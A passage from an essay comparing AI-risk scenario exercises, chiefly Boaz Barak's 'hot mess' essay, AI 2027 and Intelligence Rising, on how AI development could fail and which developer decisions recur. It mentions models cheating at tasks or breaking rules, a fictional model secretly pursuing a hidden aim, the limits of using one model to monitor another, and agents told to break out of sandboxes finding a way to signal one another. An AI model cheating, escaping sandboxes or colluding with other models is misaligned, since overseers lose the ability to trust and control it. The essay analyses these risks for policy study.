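Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers a wider range of failures in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), including misuse, misaligned AI, a takeover by a few people, and the rise of authoritarian states. He is optimistic overall, but guesses that if things go badly, the cause will be a combination of smaller failures, which he calls a "hot mess".

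In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and opposition slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government stops the general release of new models. From then on, only the companies' own researchers and the national security agencies use the best systems. China starts a secret project in response, and eventually one country believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

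In this story, the ban on releases helps cause the war, even though a cautious developer might welcome such a ban. Barak therefore wants narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. He argues that failures in secret use are easier to miss than failures in front of millions of customers. This argument suits a company that sells AI, although he writes in a personal capacity. His story leaves out that wide release also gives competitors and attackers more to copy.

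Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than stories of a sudden takeover, but he thinks current models cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, whereas Agent-4 secretly pursues an unrelated aim. If so, developers can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude. He accepts that this could change as models improve. The agents that OpenAI later told to break out of its sandboxes found a way to signal to one another. They were following instructions, so the result does not refute Barak, but it shows that models have the means to collude.

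He sees extra time for safety research as the best reason for a pause. He is less sure that governments would use the time well. He also warns that companies might compete even harder for customers during the pause if they could still sell their existing models.

### Which choices recur

The exercises differ on how AI will fail, but in several of them the outcome depends on the same decisions. OpenBrain's committee and Karnofsky's manager both have to act on evidence that might be a false alarm, and each has a competitor close enough to give them a reason to doubt it. A developer can prepare for this decision without knowing which scenario is right. It can settle in advance what evidence would make it shelve its best model, and let someone who does not benefit from continuing judge whether that evidence has appeared.

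Security is another recurring problem, because theft can end a lead before the developer has used it. The need for a government also recurs. OpenBrain slows down only after officials join the decision, and teams in *Intelligence Rising* seldom cooperate without a government. The exercises conflict on what the government should do next. OpenBrain succeeds by concentrating chips and staff in one project, whereas *AI 2040* and Barak's essay favour spreading access and power more widely.

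These similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because the exercises are not independent. One of the two people who estimated Magma's chances later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the same group produced the 18-month example. *Intelligence Rising* puts its players in a race from the start, so it cannot show whether a race would have developed otherwise.

Other features depend on a single author's choices. The 75% risk is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and war between the great powers is one of many ways Barak's "hot mess" could end. OpenBrain's recovery depends on Agent-4 not resisting and on rivals handing over their chips. A developer that copied its slowdown without those advantages could use up its two-month lead and have no way to regain it.
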